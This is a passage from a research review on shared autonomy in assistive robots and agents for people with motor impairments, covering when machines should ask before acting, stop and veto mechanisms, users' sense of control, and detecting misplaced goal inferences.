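Suppose asking the user takes 5 seconds and fixing a mistake takes 40. If the machine is 80% confident, acting without asking would lose 8 seconds on average, so asking saves 3. At 95% confidence it would lose only 2, so asking wastes 3. The longer a mistake takes to fix, the surer the machine should be before it acts without asking. If a wrongly sent email takes ten minutes to put right, the machine should ask unless it is more than 99% sure.

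Slower input makes both confirming and undoing take longer. Someone who takes twice as long over everything needs 10 seconds to confirm and 80 to undo, and the threshold for acting without asking stays at 87.5%. But sometimes only confirming takes longer. A robot that puts the wrong object back by itself may take 40 seconds however slow its user is. The threshold then falls to 75% for a user who needs 10 seconds to answer and to 50% for one who needs 20. If answering takes 40 seconds, the robot never asks. A program designed only to save time would consult fast users often and leave the slowest out of the decision.

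How long users take to answer also depends on the situation. In the feeding study, people who controlled the app by voice or with a mouth joystick couldn't use it while talking or chewing, which accounted for the largest differences in how long a bite took.

Unreliable answers also make the machine harder to correct. If it is 80% sure of its guess and receives a "no" from a switch that works 95% of the time, Bayes' rule lowers its confidence to 17%. A "no" from a switch that works 70% of the time lowers it only to 63%, so the machine would still treat the rejected guess as probably right. The user would need an average of five presses to bring its confidence below 50%. The designers could make the machine stop at any "no", but then 30% of intended yeses from the 70% switch would stop it too.

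One remedy is to count being left out of a decision as a harm in itself. Another is to let users choose when the machine asks, as the feeding robot's automatic settings do. Someone who finds confirming tiring can turn off the confirmation step that follows picking up food and keep the one for the approach to the face.

### Holding, stopping and undoing

Some machines, such as EDAN, the wheelchair with a robot arm, move only while the user keeps sending a signal, so they stop if the signal fails. Keeping up the signal can exhaust someone with weak muscles. VOSA, the camera-based system, lets the robot carry on when the user releases the joystick. This saves effort, but a user whose hand slips off gives the robot control by accident.

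The feeding robot needs only one command to start a movement. The user can stop it by pressing pause in the app or hitting a physical emergency button mounted within reach. A safety program also checks 60 times a second that the button and the force sensor are connected, and the arm stops if it receives no all-clear for half a second. Near the face, the arm also stops if it meets more than 1 newton of force, roughly the weight of a small apple.

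It helps to keep the stop command separate from the signals that move the robot. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), muscle signals drive a robot and spoken keywords turn that control on and off. Once the user has turned it off, a muscle spasm can't move the robot. Spoken keywords work only for people with reliable speech, and background noise can interfere.

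Stopping prevents further harm but doesn't reverse what has already happened, which matters more for a spilled drink than for a wrong word that is easy to delete. Designers can delay the steps that are hard to reverse. For example, the feeding robot holds each bite at a resting position before approaching the user, who can still send it back to the plate.

### Brain responses as a veto

Someone who finds it difficult to press any button might be able to object through a brain signal instead. Electrodes on the scalp can detect the error-related potential, a characteristic response that occurs when people notice an error. In choice tasks it begins with a negative peak about 80 milliseconds after the mistake, followed by a larger positive wave at 200 to 500 milliseconds. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), the main attraction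 of this response is that it is involuntary and doesn't interrupt the task, though many systems need calibrating for each user. Some brain-controlled spellers already use the response to improve their performance, and a robot could treat it as a veto.

Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, reviewed 13 studies of people working with robots. Average detection accuracy ranged from 54% to 87.2%. In one study, a simulated wheelchair planned a new route when the program detected an error-related potential, with an accuracy of 78.6%. All 13 studies took place in laboratories, and in most of them the experimenters made the robot err in 20% to 35% of trials.

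A robot good enough for daily use would err less often, so a larger share of the vetoes would be false alarms. Suppose the detector is right 87% of the time, whether or not the robot has made a mistake. If the robot errs in 10 of 100 actions, the detector catches about 9 of the errors but vetoes about 12 of the 90 correct actions, so more than half of its vetoes are false alarms. If the robot errs in 30 of 100 actions, only about a quarter are false alarms.

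The response also weakens when people are bored or have a heavy mental workload, which may happen to anyone supervising a robot through a long task. It can reflect surprise as well as disagreement. One study in the review linked it to robot movements that were hard to predict. A robot that stopped at every such signal would sometimes interrupt an action that the user wanted but that looked unexpected.

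False alarms matter less if the machine responds gently. In *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* (Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues, 2026), four people with spinal cord injuries moved a cursor using implants in the motor cortex. The researchers trained a program to recognise the brain activity that accompanies movement away from the target, which began to change at least 80 milliseconds before the cursor went wrong. When the program detected an error, it cut the cursor's speed to 30% instead of stopping it, so users could still see where it was going and correct it. A half-second false alarm would delay the cursor by about a third of a second.

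This significantly improved control and also helped in more complex tasks, such as clicking and dragging, without new calibration. But an error in this study meant a cursor moving away from its target, which leaves open whether the same activity would reveal that a machine had chosen the wrong goal.

### The feeding robot outside the laboratory

Two men with quadriplegia, Tyler Schrenk and Jonathan Ko, helped design the feeding robot and are co-authors of the study. Schrenk and the other researchers listed what can go wrong at a meal: the user coughs, the fork misses, the food falls off, the app crashes. Schrenk observed that users could deal with many of these problems if they could retry a movement, adjust the robot or steer it themselves. He died a few months before the planned trial in his home, and his friend Ko continued the work.

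In the first study, Ko and five other people with motor impairments each ate a meal in an office, conference room or cafeteria. The median bite took between 1 minute and 2 minutes 26 seconds, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. The robot picked up the food in 65% to 88% of attempts. One participant solved eight problems through the app and needed the researchers' help with one, while another solved two and needed help ten times. Usability grades ranged from F to A+. Participants generally felt more independent and in control with the robot than when a caregiver fed them. The researchers did not introduce customisation or direct control of the arm in this study.

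Ko then ate ten meals with the full system over five days at home, alternating between his bed and his wheelchair. In five meals the robot picked up at least 80% of the bites by itself, and in six it brought at least 80% to his mouth by itself. For the others he combined automatic movement with direct control.

Some of the lighting in his home confused the face detector, and he didn't want a fork coming near his eyes. He bypassed the detector and drove the fork to his mouth, but this took many small movements. He therefore changed the arm's resting position so that one button press would turn a single joint and bring the fork to his mouth.

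He also combined the robot's control with his own in other ways to pick up food. A camera mount damaged in transit made the fork land off-centre, so he sometimes let the robot move above the food, paused it and drove the rest of the way himself. When the robot couldn't find an acceptable path, he moved the arm to a better starting point and handed back control. Nanavati and colleagues had not anticipated some of these strategies, and acknowledge underestimating how often users would need customisation or control.

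Ko didn't want to control everything. When the researchers discussed letting him edit the robot's map of nearby obstacles, he told them, "Totally automate that." He had hoped to eat while working, but the robot needed too much of his attention. He also types by dictation, which he can't do while chewing. He thought it reasonable for his caregivers to feed him themselves if setting up the robot took too long.

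The trial had only one user, who had helped design the robot, and researchers set up the robot for each meal and monitored its software. The trial also didn't compare the robot with one that offered a single level of autonomy. Still, the bad lighting and the damaged mount were not staged, and Ko could not have worked around them if the robot had only offered to try again.

### Seeing what the machine has inferred

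A user can't correct a wrong guess without noticing it. If a tissue and a cup are close together, a robot arm heading for one looks much like an arm heading for the other. The user may keep steering when the robot has already guessed correctly, or relax when it is about to pick up the wrong thing. Two studies from June 2026 tried to reveal the robot's guess to the user, one through the robot's movements and the other through a screen or a voice.

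Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, had the robot choose movements that reveal its guess. For each possible movement a, the program calculates

score = λ · [log P(a | inferred goal) − log P(a | closest rival)] + Q(a)

P(a | goal) is the probability that a user with that goal would make this movement. The closest rival is whichever other goal makes that movement most likely. Q(a) is higher when the movement brings the hand closer to the inferred goal, and λ sets how much weight clarity gets.

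Suppose the tissue is 5 degrees to the left of straight ahead and the cup 5 degrees to the right, at equal distances. A hand that moves straight at the tissue also approaches the cup at 98.5% of its speed, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If the hand instead moves 20 degrees to the left of straight ahead, it approaches the tissue at 96.6% of its speed and the cup at 90.6%. The difference is 6 points, so by this measure the movement is about four times as clear, and the hand approaches the tissue only 3.4% more slowly.

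Twenty people tried the method in a simulation with two targets close together. The program paused halfway and asked whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred.

| Measure | Ordinary help | Medium clarity | High clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt that the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Identified the robot's guess | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Rated how intuitive it was (out of 10) | 3.9 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
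| Rated the collaboration (out of 10) | 4.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

With ordinary help, people identified the robot's guess about the user's goal little better than chance. Some participants thought the movements that made the guess clearest were too assertive. Fifteen people then used a joystick to move a real robot arm to one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. The clearer movements reduced their joystick effort by 27% but increased the time to reach the box from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds.

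Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. In their system, the user's share of control falls from 60% to as little as 20% as the robot's confidence rises and the hand nears the goal. If the user lets go, the robot takes over completely. They acknowledge that clear, forceful movements could make a mistake harder for the user to ignore. The user would notice the mistake sooner but have less power to correct it, which is a bad trade-off for someone whose signals are weak.

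Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, kept the robot's behaviour the same and changed only what users saw or heard. Twenty-five people from a university campus used VOSA to put groceries on shelves and to sort three of six objects into recycling bins. They compared six conditions and chose their favourite after each task.

| Condition | Preferred for shelving | Preferred for sorting |
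|---|---|---|
| Joystick alone | 4% | 8% |
| Help without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| Voice names the robot's best guess | 12% | 16% |
| Voice lists the likely guesses with their probabilities | 0% | 8% |
| Screen marks the best guess | 24% | 48% |
| Screen marks every option with its probability | 52% | 16% |

With all four kinds of feedback, the robot's guess matched the user's assigned goal more of the time and changed less often. The inference program was the same throughout, so the improvement came from how people steered once they knew what the robot had inferred. Showing the full set of probabilities had no significant advantage over showing the best guess. Trust was significantly higher than with unexplained help in only one comparison, when the screen marked the best guess in the more cluttered sorting task (5.5 out of 7, up from 4.6).

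Feedback may therefore only need to name the goal. The best way to present it could differ for people with motor impairments, whom Belsare and colleagues have not yet tested. Someone who steers with their gaze can't look at a separate screen without sending a signal, so a short spoken cue might suit them better.

### Agents that operate a computer

Users' ability to choose, check and stop the help matters more when one command starts a long series of actions. This happens with computer-using agents, which are AI systems that carry out an instruction by clicking and typing in ordinary software. Even a short instruction takes minutes to write with a scanning switch, but it could replace dozens of slow menu selections.

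Published evidence from people with motor impairments is scarce. *Choosing a PEFT Variant for Per-Patient Dysarthric ASR* (Muller, Tóth and Roberts, 2026), a paper on adapting speech recognition to one person's impaired speech, includes one first-hand account. Muller, who works through an eye-gaze interface, used the AI model Claude Opus 5 to write and debug the study's programs, calculate its statistics and draw two of its figures. The three researchers ran the code themselves, read every reported number from its output and made the decisions about design and interpretation. The account doesn't measure how much effort this saved, but it shows that a user can delegate many keystrokes and still make the decisions and check the work.

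Most of the user studies closest to this topic involve blind people and people with low vision. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues collected 1,258 commands that eight blind people gave to an agent in 12 applications over three weeks. GPT-5, the best of five models, succeeded with 52.5% of them. It dates from 2025, so current models may do better. Some failures happened because the model lost track of the conditions the user had set or didn't stop at the right point. Agents can also depend on the mouse. In *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026), an agent completed 78.3% of tasks under normal conditions but 41.7% when it could use only the keyboard.

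*Morae* (2025) describes a test in which blind and low-vision participants completed 40% of tasks with an agent and 25% with a screen reader alone. They often couldn't tell when or how the agent had finished. The paper introduces a system that pauses when the task involves a choice the user should make.

People with motor impairments who can see the screen would find it easier to follow what an agent is doing, but harder to stop it in time. If an agent acts every 3 seconds and the user needs 12 seconds to notice a mistake and press a switch, the agent will take four more actions before it stops. Pausing before every action would be safe but slow, since a user who needs 30 seconds to answer would take 15 minutes to confirm 30 steps. If only two of those steps are hard to undo, such as making a payment and sending a message, confirming just those two takes one minute.

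When an agent takes its instructions from brain signals, telling what the user commanded may become harder. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) describes a home assistant that turned a user's thoughts into complex actions without a separate command for each step. It predicts that the boundary between the user's intention and the AI's action will become almost invisible over time. The user would then need a record of what the agent did and which signals it acted on to know which actions to undo.

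## Do users accept less control in return for speed?

Researchers who build goal-inferring machines generally expect users to give up some control if a task becomes faster and easier. Those who want users to set how much the machine helps expect many users to refuse that trade, at least some of the time. User studies partly support both views. In most studies that measured users' sense of control, people felt less in control as the machine did more. Whether they minded seems to have depended on how hard the task was without help and whether they could still choose the result.

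### What it means to feel in control

Psychologists use the term sense of agency for the experience of causing and controlling events through one's own actions. They measure it explicitly by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I felt in control", and implicitly through an effect called intentional binding. In the implicit test, a person presses a key and estimates the short delay before something happens. People tend to give shorter estimates when they caused the event themselves.

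The studies described here all relied on questionnaires or comments. Yang, Patel and colleagues note in *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) that recent work has questioned whether implicit measures predict how well people do with a device.

One leading theory, the comparator model, holds that people compare what they expected an action to do with what happens, and that a noticeable mismatch weakens their sense of agency. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, turned this into a number that a robot can calculate as it moves. Their disagreement angle is the angle between the direction the user commanded and the direction the robot took:

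θ = arctan2(|a_output × a_user|, a_output · a_user)

Suppose the user pushes forward and the machine commands a move left at the same speed. If blending gives each command equal weight, the robot moves diagonally, halfway between forward and left. The cross product and the dot product are then equal, and the disagreement angle is 45 degrees. If the machine's share rises to 75%, the angle grows to 72 degrees. If the machine's command is only 10 degrees away from the user's, a 75% share produces an angle of just 7.5 degrees. By this measure, even strong help takes little control from the user when the machine steers in nearly the same direction.

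### More help, less feeling of control

Collier and her co-authors asked 24 people, most of them under 31, to guide a robot arm to a small can. The robot was given the target, so it never guessed wrong. The robot's share of control was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and participants did not know which. After trying each share, they rated four statements, for example that the arm moved as if it was obeying their will.

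Ratings on all four statements fell as the machine's share rose, while the arm's path became more direct. The correlation between path length and sense of agency was 0.52, so one accounts for about 27% of the variation in the other. But in some trials with a high machine share, the path was close to the shortest possible and the user still rated their agency above neutral.

Agency ratings were mostly low when the disagreement angle was large, as the comparator model predicts. However, raising the machine's share of control tends to increase the angle and lower the ratings, so the experiment can't show that people notice the angle itself. The angle is also calculated from the recorded command, even when the user didn't intend that command. If a spasm pushes the joystick to the right but the robot continues forward, as the user wanted, the angle is large even though the robot did the right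 thing. For people with noisy signals, the program would have to compare the robot's movement with an estimate of the command they meant to send.

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) reports the same decline in two experiments. The first compared hindsight optimisation with blending, which starts helping later. Ten people with experience in robotics used both methods to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with hindsight optimisation and noticed that they were, but felt significantly less in control.

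They also leaned towards the weaker help, blending. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimisation), where 4 meant no preference. With only ten people, this was not statistically significant. One participant said they were a little faster with the stronger help but disliked feeling that it "has a mind of its own".

The recordings suggest why opinions differed. Some people who liked the stronger help left most of the task to the robot and nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot, which suggests that it was following a different route from the one they intended. These people were still faster with its help.

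### Harder tasks change the preference

In the second experiment, 23 able-bodied people aged 19 to 59 used a robot arm to spear bites of food with a fork. This was much harder, because they had a two-axis joystick with three modes and had to turn the fork to point downwards before lining it up with a bite. Each person tried four methods five times each: direct control, blending, hindsight optimisation and full automation. The researchers analysed results from 22 of them.

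Participants felt less in control at every step from direct control to full automation, and every difference was significant. Full automation was the fastest, followed by hindsight optimisation. Blending was no faster than direct control, because it mostly helped after the user had already turned the fork. "Most of the hard work was done by me," one participant wrote. With hindsight optimisation, eight participants never had to switch modes.

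This time participants ranked hindsight optimisation significantly above blending, even though they felt less in control with it. So people do sometimes accept less control in return for speed and ease. But they did not rank hindsight optimisation significantly differently from direct control. On average, they ranked direct control above full automation, although direct control was slower and took more effort. The result supports strong help over weak, late help in a hard task, but doesn't show whether people would choose either over steering for themselves.

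Full automation took over the choice of food as well as the steering, whereas the other methods did not let the robot decide which bite to take. One participant called full automation the fastest and easiest method but complained that it ignored the marshmallow they wanted. Any dislike of full automation in this experiment may therefore reflect getting the wrong food rather than giving up steering.

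Difficulty is a plausible reason for the change between the two experiments. The researchers had chosen the first task because direct control was relatively easy. But the experiments also used different robots and joysticks, and the first group knew robotics while the second came from the general public.

### Three weeks with a robot arm

Collier's and Javdani's groups cite a study of people with spinal cord injuries as evidence that users often prefer more control. In that study, *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, Kim, Hazlett-Knudsen and colleagues (2012) worked with ten people for one to two hours a week over three weeks. On average, the participants were 41 years old and had been injured nearly 17 years earlier. Without the robot, most of them could not pick up any of the six household objects in the test, which included a juice bottle and a remote control.

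The researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups. The manual group moved and turned the robot's hand with 18 on-screen buttons. They operated these using either a trackball and switch or spoken commands. The automatic group selected an object in a camera image, and the arm moved to it and grasped it. Both groups fetched the objects from a high shelf and a low one.

In *Lessons Learned from A Three-Week Long User Study with post-SCI Patients* (Kim and Behal, 2009), the automatic group needed far less effort than the manual group. It was also faster at first, but by the end of the study the two groups took about the same time. The manual group improved significantly in both time and number of clicks, while the automatic group improved significantly only in clicks.

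After the last session, participants completed a questionnaire about how the device affected them, with scores from −3 to +3. Kim, Hazlett and colleagues report the average scores in *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*.

| Effect of the device on | Automatic group | Manual group |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 1.97 | 2.18 |
| Adaptability | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Self-esteem | 1.90 | 1.70 |
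| Overall | 2.00 | 2.19 |

The manual group was more satisfied overall, but only by 0.19 points, while scores within the automatic group had a standard deviation of 0.67. With ten people, a gap this small could easily be chance. The automatic group scored higher on self-esteem. It is safer to conclude that a large reduction in effort did not visibly increase satisfaction.

The study provides less evidence about speed. By the final week, manual control was about as fast as using the robot's autonomy, so nobody had to give up time for control. No participant tried both methods, so they could not compare them. In interviews afterwards, participants said they thought they could benefit from the robot's autonomy but also liked being in charge during manual operation.

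People who needed more clicks were less satisfied, and the correlation was much stronger in the automatic group (−0.9) than in the manual group (−0.3). Kim and colleagues conclude that people tolerate a decline in their own performance better than a decline in the machine's. Correlations from such small groups are uncertain, but Javdani's feeding experiment found a similar pattern. Of the eight people who missed a bite under full automation, five complained about the algorithm. When users shared control with the robot, they didn't blame the algorithm for failures.

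If this pattern holds, automation has to work better than direct control to satisfy users equally. In the spinal cord study, the two groups' satisfaction lines met only near the automatic system's best performance.

### Letting people set a dial

Researchers can let people set the amount of help and record what they do, instead of asking which system they prefer. In the second part of their study, Collier and colleagues gave the same 24 people a dial to set the machine's share of control. Each person made eight attempts at two tasks, grasping a tall bottle and lifting a golf ball off a tee.

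The dial started at 50% in every trial, and its average setting was at or near 50% in 53.6% of the 192 trials. The average was close to 100% in 20.3% of trials and at zero in 4.7%. The setting never changed during the movement in two thirds of trials, and it changed enough for people to notice in only 15.6%. The researchers acknowledge that the starting value may have biased the result, so the settings near 50% may not reflect a preference for sharing control equally. They also suspect that using the dial took too much attention.

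More people chose nearly full help than no help. But even at 100% help, when the system controlled the direction of movement, the arm moved only while the user pushed the joystick, and the push set its speed. The experimenters had also told users that speed didn't matter, which removed one reason for accepting more help.

The study therefore shows little about how much control people would give up to save a given amount of time. Collier and her co-authors cite an earlier experiment that comes closer. In it, users who could customise the machine's help chose less efficient settings even after trying the most efficient one.

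### What people with impairments prefer at meals

Direct control is a much worse alternative for someone who can barely move. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) studied robot feeding with ten people aged 28 to 57 who had mobility impairments. One participant estimated that eating a single piece of fruit would take him about 45 minutes if he controlled a robot arm manually. In the study, a bite took a minute and a half on average.

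All versions of the feeding robot moved by themselves. They differed in who made three decisions: how to skewer the food, when to approach the mouth, and at what angle to present the fork. The user made all three in the least automated version, and the robot made one in each of the others. The researchers also staged a mistake with each automated decision to see how people would react. Eight more people with impairments watched the trials on video.

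Neither group showed a significant preference for any version. The laboratory participants leaned towards the least automated version, although they found it took more effort than the fully automatic feeding they had tried earlier. Automating a single decision did not reduce the effort, which may be why they saw little reason to give that decision up.

On average, participants would accept a failure to pick up the food about 30% of the time and a mistake in bringing it to the mouth about 25% of the time. The feeding robot that Nanavati and her co-authors later tested failed to pick up the food in 12% to 35% of attempts, so it met the 30% standard for some users but not all. Nobody noticed the staged timing mistake, a five-second delay.

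The six people with the most severe impairments gave significantly higher ratings for control, effort and the robot's usefulness. But they rated all the versions higher, and severity of impairment did not significantly change which version people preferred. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think that people with milder impairments expect more from a robot.

Individual comments were more divided than the averages. One man with an injury at the top of the spinal cord wanted to give one command and have the robot decide everything else except its speed. A man with a milder impairment thought automatic operation was better for most things, but wanted the robot to ask him what to do after a failed attempt. In a separate test of arm speeds, people tended to prefer the faster setting when they ate alone but to feel safer with the slower one when they ate with others, perhaps because they were no longer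 watching the fork. These differences were not significant.

### Control over the result

A person can also control a robot without steering it, by deciding what it should achieve or how, and leaving the movements to the machine. Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, compared three ways of dividing this work between person and robot. Thirty healthy adults worked in pairs in a simulated kitchen, each controlling one robot. Each pair had ten minutes to serve both people the food and drink that the experimenters had assigned to them.

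With assisted teleoperation, users steered the robot with their gaze, selected objects by looking at them, and chose between two actions by imagining a left or right movement, which scalp electrodes picked up. Shared autonomy was similar, except that users looked at a destination and the robot drove there by itself. With full automation, they only chose a meal and a drink, using the brain signal. In all three versions, they could cancel a misread choice by clenching their jaw.

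| Result for 15 pairs | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 13.3% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Ran out of time | 66.7% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Average completion time (seconds) | 482.5 | 424.8 | 151.1 |
| Average time spent giving commands (seconds) | 249.5 | 142.9 | 17.1 |

The difference between 80% and 66.7% is two pairs out of fifteen, and was not significant. It can also be explained by how each system identified the user's choice. Full automation relied on the brain signal, and the decoder was right only 59% of the time in offline tests, while shared autonomy used the much more dependable eye tracker. Douglas and her co-authors warn that the gap might have been different if users of the automatic version had also chosen by gaze. The experiment therefore doesn't show that shared autonomy is generally more reliable than full automation.

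Since no pair ran out of time with full automation, the five failures must have been wrong deliveries. Participants generally preferred full automation anyway. It was much less work and quick enough to make up for its mistakes. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one and the pair can try again, full automation takes about 227 seconds per success and shared autonomy about 531. But the simulation left out the consequences of a wrong delivery, such as having to eat the wrong dinner or wait for a caregiver to clear it away.

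Participants tended to report a stronger sense of agency with shared autonomy than with full automation, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.065). They wanted the automatic version to give more feedback and let them intervene. Douglas and colleagues argue that people with severe impairments may value agency more than their healthy participants did. This is plausible, but the study has no data on it.

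The survey by Yang, Patel and their co-authors suggests that people can keep a good deal of their sense of agency when a robot works alone, if they have taught it what to do. Twenty-one adults under 35 imagined using four household robots and rated their sense of agency with each on a five-point scale. A statistical model of the answers predicts a rating of 3.4 for a robot that the user steers, 2.5 for one that learns from the user's demonstrations and then works alone, and 1.5 for an autonomous robot with the manufacturer's program. For a robot steered by a remote professional, it predicts about 1.4, or 2.6 if the user trusts the operator.

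In this survey, having somebody else in charge lowered agency more than the robot's autonomy did. Preferences also depended on the risk of the task. Most people preferred one of the two autonomous robots for fetching the mail, but they overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves when it was preparing a snack for a child with allergies. The participants were young people imagining robots, and they could all have made the snack without one. Someone who steers slowly and makes many errors might not find direct control safer.

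### Feeling in control without giving commands

A robot can also respond to what people do naturally. Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026) call this implicit control in *Control Without Control*, where they analysed comments from users of two feeding robots. The first, WAFFLE, uses glasses with a motion sensor and a contact microphone to detect chewing, talking and head movements, and brings the next bite when the wearer seems ready. Fifteen people without motor impairments and two with them tried it. The second, CRAFTT, monitors the user's face, head and gaze for signs of discomfort, and adjusts how fast the fork approaches and how close it comes. Twenty-six people without impairments tried it.

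Many users felt in control although they had given no commands. Of the comments on how intuitive or responsive the robot was, 11 of 15 about WAFFLE and 13 of 15 about CRAFTT described feeling in control because the robot responded to them. One of the two participants with impairments felt in control of the meal because the robot stopped when they wanted it to. Users felt more in control with WAFFLE than with a robot that delivered bites at fixed intervals, and found that the two took about equally little work.

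This fits the comparator model, because the robot did what people expected and they noticed no mismatch. They felt less in control when WAFFLE failed to detect that they were still chewing, or when they felt they had to sit unnaturally still. A few people preferred to signal deliberately by opening their mouths, because they then knew what would make the robot move.

The analysis has some weaknesses. Only one person coded the comments for each robot, some of the researchers had helped to build the robots, and the counts cover only the comments that mentioned a theme. Still, the comments are evidence that users can give fewer commands without having less agency, although the joystick experiments might suggest otherwise.

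Users can also feel more in control than they are. One CRAFTT user was convinced that they could stop the robot with their reactions. The robot did adapt to users' faces, but it could misread an expression, so users still need a working stop button. Gupta and colleagues suggest combining implicit control with an explicit safety override.

Users can also feel less in control than they are. In Collier's experiment, users reported little agency when the machine set the direction, although they could stop the arm at any moment by releasing the joystick. In Javdani's feeding task, some users had less control than the joystick seemed to offer. If the camera's estimate of the food's position was slightly off, hindsight optimisation kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while they tried to correct it. A questionnaire about how much control users feel they have would not reliably detect either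 problem.

### A study that would settle the question

The main weakness of this evidence is the choice of participants. Among the studies that let people use a robot, only the spinal cord study and Bhattacharjee's recruited mainly people with impairments, and each had ten people in the laboratory. Able-bodied volunteers don't depend on the robot for their next meal. They can also usually use a joystick well, which makes direct control look better to them than it would to someone with a single switch. But a person who needs help with nearly everything may care more about the few things they can decide. The present data don't show which effect is stronger.

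Most of the studies also lasted a single session. In the spinal cord study, three weeks of practice removed the speed advantage of automation. But some of Javdani's participants began to like the stronger help once they had learned how it behaved. Jonathan Ko's five days with a feeding robot at home show how a user may combine their own control with automation, but he was one person and had no other system to compare it with.

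Larger studies are possible. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (Goldau, Pascher and colleagues, 2024), 24 people with upper-limb impairments used a shared-control method in 81 trials with three input devices. Success rates were high with all three. The researchers relied mainly on participants' comments, because people's abilities differed so much that they were hard to compare statistically.

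One way round this is to have each person try every level of help and compare them only with themselves. A decisive study would do this with people who have motor impairments, in their homes, with their own switches or joysticks. They would use the levels in random order, each for a few weeks so that they had time to learn it. The way of choosing a goal would have to stay the same throughout, so that nobody rejected automation because it brought the wrong item.

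The researchers should also vary how much time the help saves. If a person turns down help that shortens a meal by 10% but accepts help that shortens it by 40%, the smallest time saving for which they would give up control lies somewhere in between. The researchers should vary the robot's error rate separately, since people may accept a fast robot only if it is usually right.

Users' actual control needs to be measured separately from the control they report feeling. Researchers could program the robot to head for the wrong object in some trials, with the participants' consent and nothing breakable on the table. A user who stops or redirects it in 15 of 20 such trials has 75% control over its mistakes.

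Finally, participants would keep the robot for some months and adjust the level of help as they liked. Half would start with the dial low and half with it high. If both halves ended up at similar settings, those settings would reflect what people want. If most people stayed where they started, their settings would reflect the default the designers chose.

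## Can a system tell when its guess is wrong?

Most robots that infer a user's goal help more as they become more confident. This works only if their confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the guesses they make with 80% confidence are right. An overconfident robot will act when it should have asked.

A program can be confident in a wrong guess because the user's goal is missing from its list of possible goals, because it treats its own movements as the user's, because the user has started steering differently in response to its help, or because its prior describes other people rather than this user.

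### A goal missing from the list

Bayes' rule only compares the goals on the list with one another. Their probabilities have to add up to 100%, so if none of them fits, the program gives most of the probability to the one that fits least badly.

Suppose a cup stands 40 degrees to the left of the robot's hand, a bottle 40 degrees to the right, and a spoon 10 degrees to the left. The user wants the spoon and pushes straight towards it, but the system's list of possible targets includes only the cup and the bottle. The push is 30 degrees from the cup's direction and 50 degrees from the bottle's. With BRACE's scoring rule, a β of 10 and equal priors, one push gives the cup a probability of 92%, and a second raises it to 99%. If the spoon had been on the list, the first push would have given the spoon a probability of 97%.

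*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) shows that a program can become certain of a wrong guess. In a simulation, a robot arm moved along the best path to a goal that was not one of the two on the program's list. The program's belief in one of the listed goals quickly rose to 100%, and a rule that based help on belief then cut the user's share of control to zero. Basing help on distance was more robust but still failed, because the path passed close to a listed goal and the robot pulled the hand towards it.

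Building the list from camera images makes a missing object less likely. *GUIDER* (2026) calls a belief over possible grasps in the scene "goal-free", but it is still a belief over a set of candidates. A list of things to grasp would not include pouring, one of the unlisted tasks that Zurek and his co-authors tested.

### Checking whether any goal fits

One remedy is to add "none of these" to the list, as a hypothesis under which the user is equally likely to push in any direction. In the spoon example, each push is 1.8 times as likely under this hypothesis as it would be if the user wanted the cup. If "none of these" starts with a probability of 10%, with the rest split equally between the cup and the bottle, it rises to 27% after one push and 80% after five. The robot can then stop helping or ask what the user wants.

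This works less well for people with noisy signals. With a β of 1, as for someone with a strong tremor, the same push is only 1.7 times as likely if the user wants the cup as it is under "none of these", but the program will still conclude that the user wants the cup. The program misses new goals if its designers allow for a lot of noise, and mistakes noise for a new goal if they allow for little.

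Zurek and colleagues estimate β from the user's movements instead of fixing it in advance. In its simplest form, the estimate for each goal is

β = (t · k) / (2 · extra cost)

where t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of values in each command, and the extra cost is how much worse the user's route is than the best route to that goal. The user's share of control is 1/β for the likeliest goal, up to a maximum of 1. After ten steps with three values each, an extra cost of 5 gives a β of 3, and the user has a third of the control. An extra cost of 20 gives a β of 0.75, and the user has full control. If β is low for every goal, the robot can ask for demonstrations and add a new goal to its list.

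Eleven people tried this in simulation. When the goal was on the list, they did as well as with ordinary blending. When it wasn't, they made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with blending, and did about as well as with no help. After five demonstrations of pouring, the robot could also help with pouring.

The researchers acknowledge that a very noisy user with a familiar goal could look like a user with a new goal. The robot would then withdraw its help from the people who need it most. Designers could reduce this problem by measuring each person's usual β on tasks with a known goal and having the robot return control only when β falls well below that level.

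*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to people who push a robot arm to correct it. The program estimates how likely it is that its model can explain a push, and learns less when that likelihood is low. Twelve people corrected the arm while it carried a cup, adjusting the cup's height above the table in two tasks and its angle in two others. In each pair of tasks, the robot's model included the feature being corrected in one task and lacked it in the other. The method significantly reduced mistaken learning when the model lacked the feature, and made no significant difference when the model included it.

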